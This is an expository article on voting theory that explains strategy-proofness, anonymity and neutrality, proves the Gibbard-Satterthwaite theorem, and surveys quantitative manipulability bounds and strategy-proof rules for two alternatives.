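# Strategy-proofness, anonymity and neutrality in voting: impossibility with three or more alternatives, explicit rules with two

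## Voting rules and the three requirements

In social choice theory, a voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting a preference, anonymous if it treats all voters alike, and neutral if it treats all alternatives alike. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into a collective result. The same mathematics applies to elections and to a committee hiring one of several applicants. Each of the three requirements looks modest alone, but how far a group can have them together depends largely on how many alternatives could win.

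### Ballots, profiles and rules

Suppose there are n voters and m alternatives, named a, b, c and so on. Each voter submits a ballot, which ranks the alternatives from best to worst. For example, the ballot abc ranks a first, b second and c last. A profile is the list of all the ballots, one per voter. A voting rule is a function that picks exactly one winner for every profile, so it must include a way to settle ties.

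A strict ballot never ranks two alternatives as equal. With three alternatives there are six strict ballots, and thirteen ballots if voters may also express indifference. With two alternatives the numbers are two and three. Ballots here are strict unless otherwise stated.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly. Three voters and two alternatives make eight profiles and therefore 2⁸ = 256 rules, few enough to list. A third alternative raises the number of profiles to 216 and the number of rules to 3²¹⁶, which has 104 digits. Theorists therefore tend to start with properties that a good rule should have and ask which rules, if any, have them.

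Being onto is a very weak requirement. It means only that every alternative wins at some profile, which excludes a rule that always elects the same alternative. A rule is efficient if an alternative never wins when another is at least as good for every voter and better for some. With strict ballots, this means that y cannot win if everyone ranks x above y. Every efficient rule is onto, because an alternative at the top of all ballots has to win. An onto rule need not be efficient, since a rule that elects whatever voter 1 ranks last is onto but can elect an alternative that everyone ranks last. A rule is dictatorial if one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

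### Strategy-proofness

Under plurality voting, the alternative that the most voters rank first wins. Here, ties go to the tied alternative that comes earliest in the alphabet, so a wins any tie it is in. Of seven voters, three rank abc, three rank bac, and one ranks cba.

| Ballot of the last voter | a first | b first | c first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cba (honest) | 3 | 3 | 1 | a, on the tie-break |
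| bca (misreport) | 3 | 4 | 0 | b |

The last voter gets a, their lowest-ranked alternative, by voting honestly, but can get b instead by naming it first. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives an even smaller example of this manipulation, with three voters who each have a different favourite.

A voting rule f selects a winner f(P) at each profile P, where Pᵢ is voter i's ballot. Voter i can manipulate f at P if submitting some other ballot, while everyone else's ballot stays the same, would elect an alternative ranked above f(P) on Pᵢ. If no profile gives any voter such an opportunity, f is strategy-proof.

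The rule in the example also fails monotonicity, a closely related property. A rule is monotone if a winner keeps winning when no voter moves any alternative from below it to above it. The last voter ranks a at the bottom both before and after the change, so no alternative has moved from below a to above it, yet a loses.

The definition of strategy-proofness concerns one voter acting alone. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, recounts a vote in the Roman senate that follows the same pattern as the example, on a larger scale. In that vote, 102 senators ranked abc, 101 ranked bac and 100 ranked cba. Pliny pressed for a plurality vote, which a would have won if everyone had voted sincerely, but the last group voted for b and b won. If ties went to a, no single senator could have gained by voting insincerely, because one switch from c to b would only have tied b with a at 102.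 Two switches would have been enough for b to win. A group can therefore manipulate at a profile where no single voter can. Plurality still fails strategy-proofness, because a single voter can gain at other profiles, such as the one with seven voters.

Strategy-proofness is a claim about voters' incentives, not a prediction that they will be honest. People may vote honestly under a rule that they could manipulate, from principle or because they don't know how others will vote. They may also misreport under a strategy-proof rule, by mistake or to please someone who is watching. The definition allows the manipulator to know every other ballot. Grossi calls this generally unrealistic but defends it as a worst-case assumption, because nobody designing a rule can tell in advance how much voters will know. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda instead assumed that voters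 would be honest. His rule gives points for each position on a ballot. The French Academy of Sciences tried it and dropped it because members could manipulate it, and Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men".

Manipulation can do harm in several ways. Conitzer and Walsh give the familiar example of a third candidate whose supporters vote for someone else to avoid wasting their votes. This may be harmless, but if voters desert a candidate whom most of them like and nobody expects to win, the returns won't show how popular that candidate was. Well-informed voters also cast more effective ballots, and everyone spends effort on guessing how others will vote that they could have spent on the issue itself. Grossi adds that this guessing leads to more guessing, as each voter adjusts to the adjustments they expect from the others. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that some writers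 think strategic voting gives democrats nothing to worry about. The disadvantage to less informed voters is probably the hardest of these harms to dismiss, since it remains even when strategic voting leads to a good winner.

The modern study of strategic voting began with a passing remark in *Stability in voting* (Dummett and Farquharson, 1961), a paper mainly about conditions on preferences that make the outcome of a majority game stable. As Salles recalls in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, the remark appeared in the paper's first pages. Dummett and Farquharson wrote, without offering a proof, that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which strategic voting never benefits a voter. Gibbard proved the conjecture in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) for every nontrivial voting system in which chance plays no part, and Mark Satterthwaite published an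 independent proof in 1975.

### Anonymity

A rule f is anonymous if exchanging ballots among voters never changes the winner. Formally, f(Pπ) = f(P) for every profile P and every permutation π of the voters, where Pπ is the profile in which voter i casts the ballot that voter π(i) cast in P. An anonymous rule can therefore depend only on how many voters cast each ballot. With seven voters and three alternatives, this reduces 279,936 profiles to 792 tallies.

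Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is anonymous. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, constructs a rule that fails only anonymity by giving one voter a double vote. Suppose four voters choose between a and b by majority and voter 1's ballot counts twice, so there are five votes and no ties. If voters 1 and 2 want a and the others want b, a wins by three to two. If voters 1 and 3 then exchange ballots, a still has two supporters, but b wins by three to two. The rule is neutral, and it is strategy-proof because with two alternatives a misreport only takes weight away from the one the voter prefers.

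Voter 1 is not a dictator under this rule, since the other three voters can outvote the double ballot. The absence of a dictator is therefore a far weaker condition than anonymity, because it rules out only the most extreme inequality. The philosopher and voting theorist Michael Dummett wanted a stronger condition, that no voter should be able to impose even a single alternative on the group. Salles places this condition between anonymity and the absence of a dictator, which is roughly right in spirit, although an anonymous rule can violate it. For example, if a wins whenever at least one voter prefers it to b, the rule treats all voters equally, but each of them can impose a.

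Anonymity, in the technical sense, means that the result does not depend on who cast which ballot, whether or not the ballots are secret. A roll-call vote decided by simple majority is anonymous even though everyone sees every vote. American presidential elections use secret ballots but are not anonymous, because the result depends on which states the votes come from. Exchanging the ballots of two voters in different states can change the winner.

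The case for anonymity is political equality. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, connect it with the political theorist Robert Dahl, who counted voting equality among citizens as one of five criteria for democratic decision-making. The case is weaker when the voters are not individual citizens, and institutions often depart from anonymity on purpose. For example, only the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have a veto.

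### Neutrality

Neutrality is the corresponding condition for alternatives. For any permutation ρ of the alternatives, let ρP be the profile obtained by replacing each alternative x with ρ(x) on every ballot of P. A rule f is neutral if f(ρP) = ρ(f(P)) for every ρ and P, which means that relabelling the alternatives on all ballots relabels the winner in the same way.

Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking fails this test. If we exchange the names a and b on every ballot in the seven-voter example, we get three ballots bac, three abc and one cab. Since a won before the exchange, b should win now. But a and b again tie with three first places each, and a wins again on the tie-break.

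A two-thirds requirement violates only neutrality. Suppose a proposal a wins if at least two thirds of the voters prefer it, and the status quo b wins otherwise. The rule is anonymous because all voters count equally, and it is strategy-proof because nobody can help their preferred side by voting for the other. It is not neutral because, with nine voters, five supporters are enough for b to win, but a needs six.

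Neither neutrality nor efficiency implies the other. Under minority rule, an odd number of voters choose between a and b, and the alternative with fewer votes wins. This rule is neutral because it treats the two alternatives alike, but it is inefficient because it elects b when everybody prefers a. It is also easy to manipulate. If two of three voters prefer a, b wins, but either of those two can make a win by voting for b. The two-thirds rule is not neutral, but it is efficient because each alternative needs at least one supporter to win.

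In an election between people, neutrality matters because no candidate should start with an advantage that the voters did not give them. Even a tie-break rule can create such an advantage. French electoral law awards a tied election to the older candidate, and parties in some elections favour older candidates as a result. A coin toss, which settled a mayoral race in San Teodoro in the Philippines in 2013, would be fairer to the candidates, but the ballots alone would no longer determine the winner. For constitutional amendments, many legislatures want a bias towards the status quo because they regard a wrong change as worse than a missed one. Neutrality is a sensible default for choosing among candidates, but it is much more debatable for choosing between change and no change.

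The axiomatic study of anonymity and neutrality goes back to Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (*Econometrica*, 1952). May considered only two alternatives, and allowed indifferent voters and tied results. In Hansen's presentation, each voter's preference is 1, 0 or −1, as is the group's decision, and neutrality means that reversing the sign of every vote reverses the sign of the decision. Anonymity is called "egalitarian" there.

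### Two possible winners, or more

With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule is strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral. With three or more alternatives, no deterministic rule that picks a single winner has all three properties if voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

A reasonable attempt to meet all three requirements with five voters and three alternatives is to elect the alternative with the most first places. A tie for the lead can occur only when two alternatives have two first places each and the third has one, and a head-to-head majority vote on the same ballots then decides between the leaders. This rule always produces one winner, is anonymous, neutral and efficient, and has no dictator, but it is not strategy-proof. Suppose two voters rank abc, two bca and one cab. Alternatives a and b tie for the lead, and a beats b by three to two. If one of the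 bca voters reports cba instead, a and c tie, and c beats a by three to two. That voter prefers c to a and so gains by misreporting.

A different tie-break would not have fixed the rule. The impossibility depends on how many alternatives can win, which may be fewer than the number on the ballot. Suppose that five voters rank a, b and c, and the rule ignores c and elects whichever of a and b the majority ranks higher. This rule is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it is neither onto nor neutral, because c cannot win even if everyone ranks it first. When three or more alternatives can win, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a rule is strategy-proof only if one fixed voter chooses among the possible winners. When only two can win, many rules are strategy-proof, but majority rule is the only one that also treats all voters equally and both possible winners equally, provided the number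 of voters is odd and ballots are strict.

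## Three or more possible winners: the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept every profile of strict ballots. If such a rule is strategy-proof and has at least three possible winners, it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite among these always wins. Conversely, every dictatorial rule is strategy-proof, because the dictator already gets their favourite among the possible winners and no other voter's ballot affects the result.

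*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) lists all strategy-proof rules for strict ballots. Either one fixed voter chooses from some fixed set of alternatives, or the rule is monotone and has exactly two possible winners. If the fixed set has only one member, the same alternative always wins. Of the 3²¹⁶ rules for three voters and three alternatives, only the three dictatorships are both onto and strategy-proof.

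Only alternatives that can win count toward the theorem's minimum of three, and real ballots sometimes include candidates who cannot win. Mossel and Rácz mention a dead man who was on a ballot in the 2010 New York State Senate elections and received 828 votes.

Under a strategy-proof rule, the winner also does not depend on where voters rank the alternatives that cannot win. Suppose a voter changes a ballot without changing the order of the possible winners, and the winner changes from x to y. Since x and y are both possible winners, the voter ranks them in the same order on both ballots. If x is higher, a voter whose honest ballot is the new one gains by submitting the old one. If y is higher, a voter whose honest ballot is the old one gains by submitting the new one. In both cases, the rule is not strategy-proof. We can therefore delete the alternatives that never win, and it is enough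 to prove the theorem for onto rules with three or more alternatives.

The theorem assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality, but its conclusion rules out anonymity when there are two or more voters. If voter 1 is the dictator and ranks a first while voter 2 ranks b first, exchanging their ballots changes the winner from a to b. A dictatorship is still neutral if the dictator can choose any alternative, because the rule then treats all alternatives alike.

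### The proof

In *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reny (2001) uses a single procedure to prove both theorems. Eliaz (2004), in *Social aggregators*, traces the idea to Geanakoplos, who found a dictator by starting from identical ballots and changing them step by step. The proof below follows Reny's procedure for an onto, strategy-proof rule with three alternatives a, b and c.

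We say that one alternative overtakes another on a ballot when it moves from below the other to above it. If ballots change but no alternative overtakes the winner on any of them, a monotone rule still elects that winner.

Every strategy-proof rule is monotone. Suppose a wins, and the voters then change their ballots without moving any alternative from below a to above it. We can make these changes one voter at a time. Suppose the winner first changes, from a to another alternative b, when voter i replaces an old ballot with a new one. If i ranked b above a on the old ballot, a voter whose honest ballot is the old one would gain by submitting the new one, which strategy-proofness rules out. So i ranked a above b on the old ballot, and therefore also on the new one. But then a voter whose honest ballot is the new one would gain by submitting the old one, which elects a. Strategy-proofness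 rules this out too, so a must keep winning. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, proves this lemma in the same way.

An onto, monotone rule must elect a unanimous favourite. Because the rule is onto, every alternative a wins at some profile. If every voter moves a to the top of their ballot and reorders the other alternatives in any way, no alternative rises above a, so a still wins by monotonicity. Therefore a wins at every profile where all voters rank it first.

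The rule must also be efficient. Suppose b won even though every voter ranked a above it. If we moved a to the top of every ballot, nothing would overtake b, so b would still win. But a would now be everyone's favourite, so a would have to win.

Let every voter submit the ballot acb, so that a wins. Change voter 1's ballot to bac, then voter 2's, and so on. All voters rank a above c throughout, so by efficiency c never wins. Once every ballot has changed, b is the unanimous favourite and wins. Therefore there is a first voter k, called the pivotal voter, whose change makes b win instead of a. The rest of the proof shows that k is a dictator.

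| Profile | Voters before k | Voter k | Voters after k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b |
| 3 | bca | bac | cab | b |
| 4 | bca | abc | cab | a |
| 5 | cba | acb | cab | a |
| 6 | cba | acb | cba | a |

The winners at profiles 1 and 2 follow from the choice of k. (Just before the change, k's ballot was acb, not abc, but a is at the top of both, so a wins with either.) Between profiles 2 and 3, a drops on the other voters' ballots but nothing overtakes b, so b still wins.

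Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in that k has put a back above b. If c won at profile 4, it would also win at profile 3, since nothing overtakes c in moving from profile 4 to profile 3. If b won at profile 4, it would also win at profile 1, since nothing overtakes b in moving from profile 4 to profile 1. But c does not win at profile 3 and b does not win at profile 1, so a wins at profile 4. It also wins at profile 5, where c has risen on some ballots without overtaking a.

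Only the last change, from profile 5 to profile 6, needs a third alternative. Here b overtakes a on the ballots of all the voters after k, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a still wins. If c won at profile 6, it would also win at profile 5, because nothing overtakes c when a and b change places below it. But a wins at profile 5, so c cannot win at profile 6. Nor can b, because every voter ranks c above b and the rule is efficient. Therefore a wins at profile 6.

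Without c, b could win here. For example, under majority rule with three voters and two alternatives, voter 2 is pivotal when the voters switch from a to b in order, but b wins two to one if voter 2 alone supports a.

At profile 6, a wins although every voter except k ranks it last. We can change this profile into any other in which k ranks a first without moving any alternative from below a to above it on any ballot. So a wins whenever k ranks it first, however the others vote. By the same argument, every other alternative also has a voter who can make it win by ranking it first. Two different voters cannot have this power over two different alternatives, because both alternatives would have to win when each voter ranked their own first. One voter therefore has this power over every alternative and is a dictator. If there are more than three alternatives, the same proof works with the extra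 ones placed directly below c on every ballot in the table.

Demuynck instead presents a proof by Arunava Sen, which begins with two voters. Suppose their favourites are a and b but c wins. If voter 1 raises b to second place, the winner must be b or c, since only b has moved. It cannot be c, because both voters now rank b above c, so b wins. If voter 2 instead raises a to second place, a wins for the same reason. If both voters make these changes, monotonicity implies that a and b both win, which is impossible. The winner is therefore always one of the two favourites, and a check of cases shows that it is always the same voter's favourite.

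For more than two voters, Sen's proof treats voters 1 and 2 as a bloc that casts one ballot twice. The resulting rule has one voter fewer and is still strategy-proof, so by induction it has a dictator. If that dictator is outside the bloc, the same voter dictates the original rule. If the dictator is the bloc, the proof fixes everyone else's ballots and applies the two-voter result to voters 1 and 2. Power cannot pass from one of them to the other when a third voter changes their ballot, because the third voter could then manipulate the rule by giving power to whichever of the two had the favourite they preferred. Reny's argument is quicker, but Sen's shows more clearly that two voters are enough to produce the full conflict.

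Researchers continue to publish other proofs of the theorem. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, orders efficient rules that depend only on voters' first choices by how manipulable they are and by how much dictatorial power they give. *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (2014) shows that the argument is shorter if the rule is neutral.

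### Monotone rules and game forms

Reny's argument uses strategy-proofness only to establish monotonicity, so it also proves the 1977 Muller-Satterthwaite theorem that every onto, monotone rule with at least three alternatives is dictatorial.

For strict ballots the two properties are equivalent. Suppose a rule is monotone but some voter, who ranks b above a, can change the winner from a to b by misreporting. If the voter switches from the honest ballot to one with b first and a second, no alternative overtakes a, so a still wins. If the voter switches to that same ballot from the misreport, no alternative overtakes b, so b still wins. The same profile cannot have two winners, so the manipulation is impossible.

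The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem is still worth stating separately because monotonicity does not concern lying. Even a group whose members always vote honestly may want a winner to keep winning when rankings change but no voter moves another alternative above it. With three or more possible winners, no rule without a dictator guarantees this. It is less clear whether that is a serious loss. In the seven-voter plurality example, a loses when one voter who ranks it last moves b above c. Since b is a's main rival, a supporter of plurality may think that a should lose.

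In 1973 Gibbard proved a more general theorem that does not require voters to rank anything. It concerns game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Each player chooses a strategy, such as a ballot, a set of grades or approvals, or a plan for several rounds of voting, and the strategies together determine the outcome. Vlek defines the terms in *Allan Gibbard*. A strategy is dominant for a player with given preferences if no other strategy would give that player a better outcome, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every possible preference. A dictator is a player who, for each possible outcome, has a strategy that secures it. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

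This result also applies to approval voting, where each voter approves as many alternatives as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Because voters don't submit rankings, it may be hard to tell what a dishonest ballot would be. Suppose there are three voters, ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet, and our voter ranks cba. If one of the others approves only b and the other only c, our voter must not approve b, since that would elect b instead of c. If one approves only a and the other only b, our voter must approve b, since otherwise a wins. No ballot is best in both situations, so approval voting is not straightforward.

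We can derive Gibbard's theorem from the theorem for voting rules. Given a straightforward game form, we choose a dominant strategy for each player and each strict ranking. The players submit rankings, and we play the chosen strategies on their behalf. This gives a strategy-proof voting rule, because a misreport could only replace a dominant strategy with another strategy.

The rule also has the same possible outcomes as the game form. Suppose that some strategies produce x and that every player ranks x first. If the players switch one by one to their dominant strategies, the outcome remains x, because a dominant strategy cannot give a player anything worse than x. With three or more outcomes, the voting rule therefore has a dictator, say player k.

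We must still check that k can secure x in the game form itself, where the others might play any strategy. Suppose k plays the dominant strategy for a ranking with x first, but the others can still force some other outcome y. If they all ranked y first, they could switch to their own dominant strategies and the outcome would still be y. The voting rule would then elect y when k ranked x first, which contradicts k's dictatorship.

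Unlike the theorem for voting rules, this one has a false converse. Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain, in which case the others use Borda's rule. Voter 1 is a dictator, but the others can sometimes gain by voting strategically when voter 1 abstains.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, about two decades older, concerns procedures that turn a profile into a group ranking. It places two requirements on them. The first is that the group ranks x above y whenever every voter does. The second, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. With at least three alternatives, any procedure that meets both requirements and always gives a consistent ranking copies the ranking of one fixed voter.

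We can derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem by turning a voting rule into a procedure that ranks the alternatives. The procedure compares x and y by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and ranking the winner higher. Efficiency ensures that x or y wins. Monotonicity ensures that the order of the other alternatives doesn't affect which one wins, so the procedure satisfies independence.

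The comparisons cannot form a cycle either. When every voter moves three alternatives x, y and z to the top of the ballot, one of them wins, say x. If every voter then moves y below the other two, no alternative rises above x on any ballot, so x still wins and therefore beats z. By the same argument, x beats y. So one of any three alternatives beats the other two, which rules out a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, some voter is then a dictator for the rankings, and that voter is also a dictator for the voting rule.

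Zorin-Kranich (2015), in *Dictatorship theorems*, instead builds the ranking by moving each successive winner to the bottom of the ballots. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derives the theorem from Arrow's in a formal language, so that a computer can check the proof, and discusses gaps in published proofs.

Eliaz explains more closely what the two theorems share, using a property called preference reversal. A procedure has this property if, whenever the group's verdict between a and b reverses, at least one voter has reversed their own preference in the same direction. For a voting rule, this means the winner cannot change from a to b unless b overtakes a on some voter's ballot. Eliaz shows that monotone voting rules have this property, as do ranking procedures that meet Arrow's conditions. With three or more alternatives, efficiency and preference reversal together imply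 a dictator in both settings. Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, derives both theorems from another general result, which also covers Amartya Sen's theorem on the impossibility of a Paretian liberal.

So strategic voting and inconsistent group rankings have a common source, though they aren't necessarily equally serious. A committee that needs only one decision may not care whether its rankings are consistent, but it can hardly ignore voters' incentives to misreport their preferences.

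### Objections to the premises

The theorem requires the rule to work for every possible profile, but voters' preferences often have some structure. If voters are choosing a tax rate and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, electing the median ideal is strategy-proof and has no dictator. This is probably the most successful objection to the theorem, since it gives usable rules for some real decisions. But restricting the profiles does not always help. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, remove every profile at which all voters agree in ranking one alternative above another. They find that a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners must still be dictatorial, which is striking because the proof above uses such agreement at several points. A group choosing among job applicants often has no reason to expect its members' preferences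 to have the right kind of structure.

A second premise is that the rule always picks exactly one winner. If three voters submit abc, bca and cab, the ballots favour no alternative, so demanding a single winner may seem unreasonable, and a rule could instead return all three as tied. But the group usually has to act on one of them in the end, and voters who can foresee how it will break the tie may vote with that in mind. Having the rule return a whole ranking doesn't solve the problem either, since *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves an impossibility for anonymous rules of this kind that respect unanimity.

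The exclusion of chance is easier to challenge. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice treats voters equally and gives nobody a reason to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof lottery is a random mixture of schemes, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or lets only two alternatives win. Voters can therefore be equal before the draw, but a single voter may still decide the result, which many groups would not accept for an important decision.

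Finally, strategy-proofness requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, which may be too demanding. In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin start from a society's objectives, defined as the best outcomes for each configuration of preferences. On this view, honest ballots are only a means, and it may be enough for strategic voters to reach a good outcome. A weaker requirement is that the ballots form an equilibrium, where each voter's ballot is a best reply to the ballots the others actually cast.

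But equilibrium alone guarantees little. If three voters all vote for c under plurality, none of them can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even if everyone ranks c last. Ruling out such cases requires assumptions about what voters know and expect, which are unnecessary when every voter has a dominant strategy.

A practical version of this objection is that opportunities to manipulate may be too rare or too hard to find to matter. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick constructed a rule under which finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote. These results concern the hardest cases, and finding a profitable misreport may still be easy in most others.

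### How often manipulation is possible

The original theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile, which would hardly matter among billions. Quantitative versions give a minimum frequency of manipulable profiles. They assume impartial culture, meaning that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. They also need a measure of how far a rule is from the exceptions to the theorem, because a rule that differs from a dictatorship at only one profile may be manipulable at very few profiles. The usual measure, ε, is the share of profiles at which one would have to change the winner to turn the rule into an exception.

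Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues proved the first such result in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011; preliminary version 2008). Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended it to four or more alternatives for neutral rules in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), and Mossel and Rácz then removed the assumption of neutrality. In the table, C and C′ are positive constants.

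| Result | Alternatives | Neutrality assumed? | Event | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | A random misreport by a random voter succeeds | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Yes | A random misreport by a random voter succeeds | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Yes | Some voter can manipulate | ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | Some voter can manipulate | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

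With three alternatives, the result holds without neutrality, but neutrality improves the bound. Friedgut and colleagues first show that if misreports rarely succeed, the choice between a and b depends very little on where voters rank c. They then use the rule to build a group comparison for each pair of alternatives, and show that these comparisons rarely form a cycle. By quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, the frequency of cycles is at least proportional to ε for neutral rules, while the known lower bound without neutrality is proportional to ε³. This frequency is also at most proportional to the square root of the success rate of misreports, so the lower bound on the success rate is proportional to ε² for neutral rules and to ε⁶ without neutrality. They call the constant C′ for neutral rules reasonable, but C is so small that they regard the result without neutrality as purely asymptotic.

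The proof by Isaksson and colleagues depends on neutrality. They treat each profile as a point and connect two points if they differ in one ballot. The rule then divides the points into regions, one for each winner, and every manipulation crosses a border between two regions. If a rule is far from the exceptions, at least two borders are large, and different voters can cross them. Without neutrality, these two borders might share an alternative, as the border between a and b and the border between a and c do. Neutrality makes the borders between all pairs of alternatives equally large for any given voter, so the proof can use a border between a and b and another between c and d. It therefore needs at least four alternatives. Neutrality also makes every alternative win equally often, so the rule cannot be close to having only two possible winners.

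They next draw paths from one border to the other. Somewhere along each path, they find either a manipulation directly or at least three different winners among profiles that differ only in two voters' ballots. In the second case, they hold all the other ballots fixed and apply the original theorem to those two voters, which yields a manipulation. They then get the bound by counting how many paths can lead to the same manipulable profile.

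Mossel and Rácz had to handle borders that share an alternative. They group profiles by which voters prefer a to b, and do the same for a and c. In some groups, nearly every profile lies on the corresponding border. If such groups are common for both borders, reverse hypercontractivity implies that many profiles lie on both borders at once, even though voters' preferences between the two pairs are correlated. The original theorem for two voters then gives a manipulation near each of these profiles. Otherwise, they use separate arguments about the edges of the groups. Removing the neutrality assumption is useful because most common rules break ties in a way that treats voters equally and so cannot always be neutral.

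These bounds weaken the case for protecting elections by making manipulation hard to compute. Isaksson and colleagues show that, for a neutral rule, randomly reordering four adjacent alternatives on a random voter's ballot succeeds as a manipulation with a probability that falls only polynomially in n and m. A computer that can evaluate the rule will therefore find manipulations by trial and error in a manageable number of attempts, at least if ballots are random. Mossel and Rácz extend this result to rules that are not neutral.

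For elections of ordinary size, however, the bounds are extremely small. With 100 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the bound for neutral rules is about 10⁻³⁰, which still guarantees an enormous number of manipulable profiles because there are about 10¹³⁸ profiles in total. The bound without neutrality is about 10⁻²⁸⁸, which is less than one profile and so adds nothing to the original theorem. With 1,000 voters it does, because the number of profiles grows much faster than the bound shrinks. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and they did not try to optimize them. The true frequency may be far higher, but some decline with the number of voters is unavoidable. Friedgut and colleagues point out that under plurality, the share of profiles that any single voter can manipulate is at most of order 1/√n.

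These results are also hard to apply to real elections, because real ballots are not uniformly random. Random ballots give every alternative the same expected support, which makes close results unusually common. If one alternative is even slightly more popular than the others, the chance that a single ballot decides a plurality election falls exponentially as the electorate grows. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that real votes may be far from uniform, and that no such result could hold for every distribution, since some distributions contain only profiles where nobody can manipulate. They add that only a small minority of voters may have opportunities to manipulate. The bounds also don't account for what voters know. The results therefore rule out a general claim that manipulation is negligible under random voting, but they give no estimate of how often people could manipulate an actual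 election.

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how powerful a misreport can be compared with extra honest votes. Under Borda's rule, a lie can widen the gap between two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot from one point to m − 1, while each extra copy of the honest ballot widens it by one. It can therefore take m − 2 extra copies to match a lie. The paper proves that no anonymous, onto rule can guarantee in general that fewer copies are enough. With three alternatives, this means only that some voter can gain by lying, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem already implies. With ten, every such rule has a situation in which a voter would rather lie than cast seven extra honest votes.

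## Strategy-proofness and anonymity with two alternatives: winning coalitions and quotas

With only two alternatives, the impossibility no longer holds, and we can give a complete list of strategy-proof rules. A strict ballot ranks either a above b or b above a, so it is a vote for one of them. A profile is therefore determined by the set of voters who vote for a, whom we call the supporters of a. Everyone else supports b.

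### A single lie, which helps the other side

With three alternatives, a voter can gain by promoting a compromise, as the last voter did in the seven-voter plurality election. With two, a voter can lie only by voting for the alternative they oppose. This lie can help them only if an extra vote sometimes makes a winning alternative lose, so a rule is strategy-proof exactly when that never happens.

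This is the simplest case of the equivalence between strategy-proofness and monotonicity. If we fix every ballot except voter i's, there are four possibilities.

| Winner if i votes for a | Winner if i votes for b | Can i gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | No, i's vote changes nothing |
| b | b | No, i's vote changes nothing |
| a | b | No, i gets whichever alternative i votes for |
| b | a | Yes, whichever alternative i prefers |

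In the last row, an extra vote for a makes a lose. A rule is strategy-proof if and only if this never happens at any profile. Adding several supporters then never makes a lose either, since they can be added one at a time. The condition also covers b, since b gains a supporter whenever a loses one.

Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, give an example where an extra vote can make an alternative lose. Under their parity rule, an odd number of voters choose between a and b, and the alternative with an odd number of votes wins. Suppose that voters 1 and 2 prefer b and voter 3 prefers a. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with one vote. If voter 1 switches to a, then b, voter 1's preferred alternative, wins with one vote. The parity rule is anonymous, neutral and efficient, so those three properties together do not guarantee strategy-proofness.

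The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem needs a third alternative to show that the pivotal voter is a dictator. With only two alternatives, a pivotal voter can still be found but may not be a dictator. Under majority rule, for example, a voter can be pivotal at one profile and unable to change the outcome at another.

### Winning coalitions

A winning coalition for a is a group of voters whose joint support guarantees that a wins, however the others vote. For a strategy-proof rule, we only need to check the case where everyone outside the group votes for b, because if a wins then, it still wins when some outsiders switch to a. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, define winning coalitions by this case alone and note that the two definitions agree for strategy-proof rules. The definitions differ under the parity rule. With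 three voters, a wins if one voter supports it and the other two oppose it, but loses if one of those opponents switches to a.

Let F be the family of all winning coalitions for a under a strategy-proof rule. F is closed under adding members, meaning that if a coalition belongs to F, so does every coalition that contains it. By the worst-case test, a wins at a profile exactly when its supporters form a coalition in F. Conversely, take any family that is closed under adding members, and let a win exactly when its supporters form a coalition in the family. An extra supporter can never take the group out of the family, so this rule is strategy-proof. Each such family therefore gives one strategy-proof rule, and there are no others.

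If F is empty, b always wins. If F contains the coalition with no members, it contains every coalition, so a always wins. In all other cases the rule is onto and efficient, because a wins when everyone votes for it and loses when nobody does.

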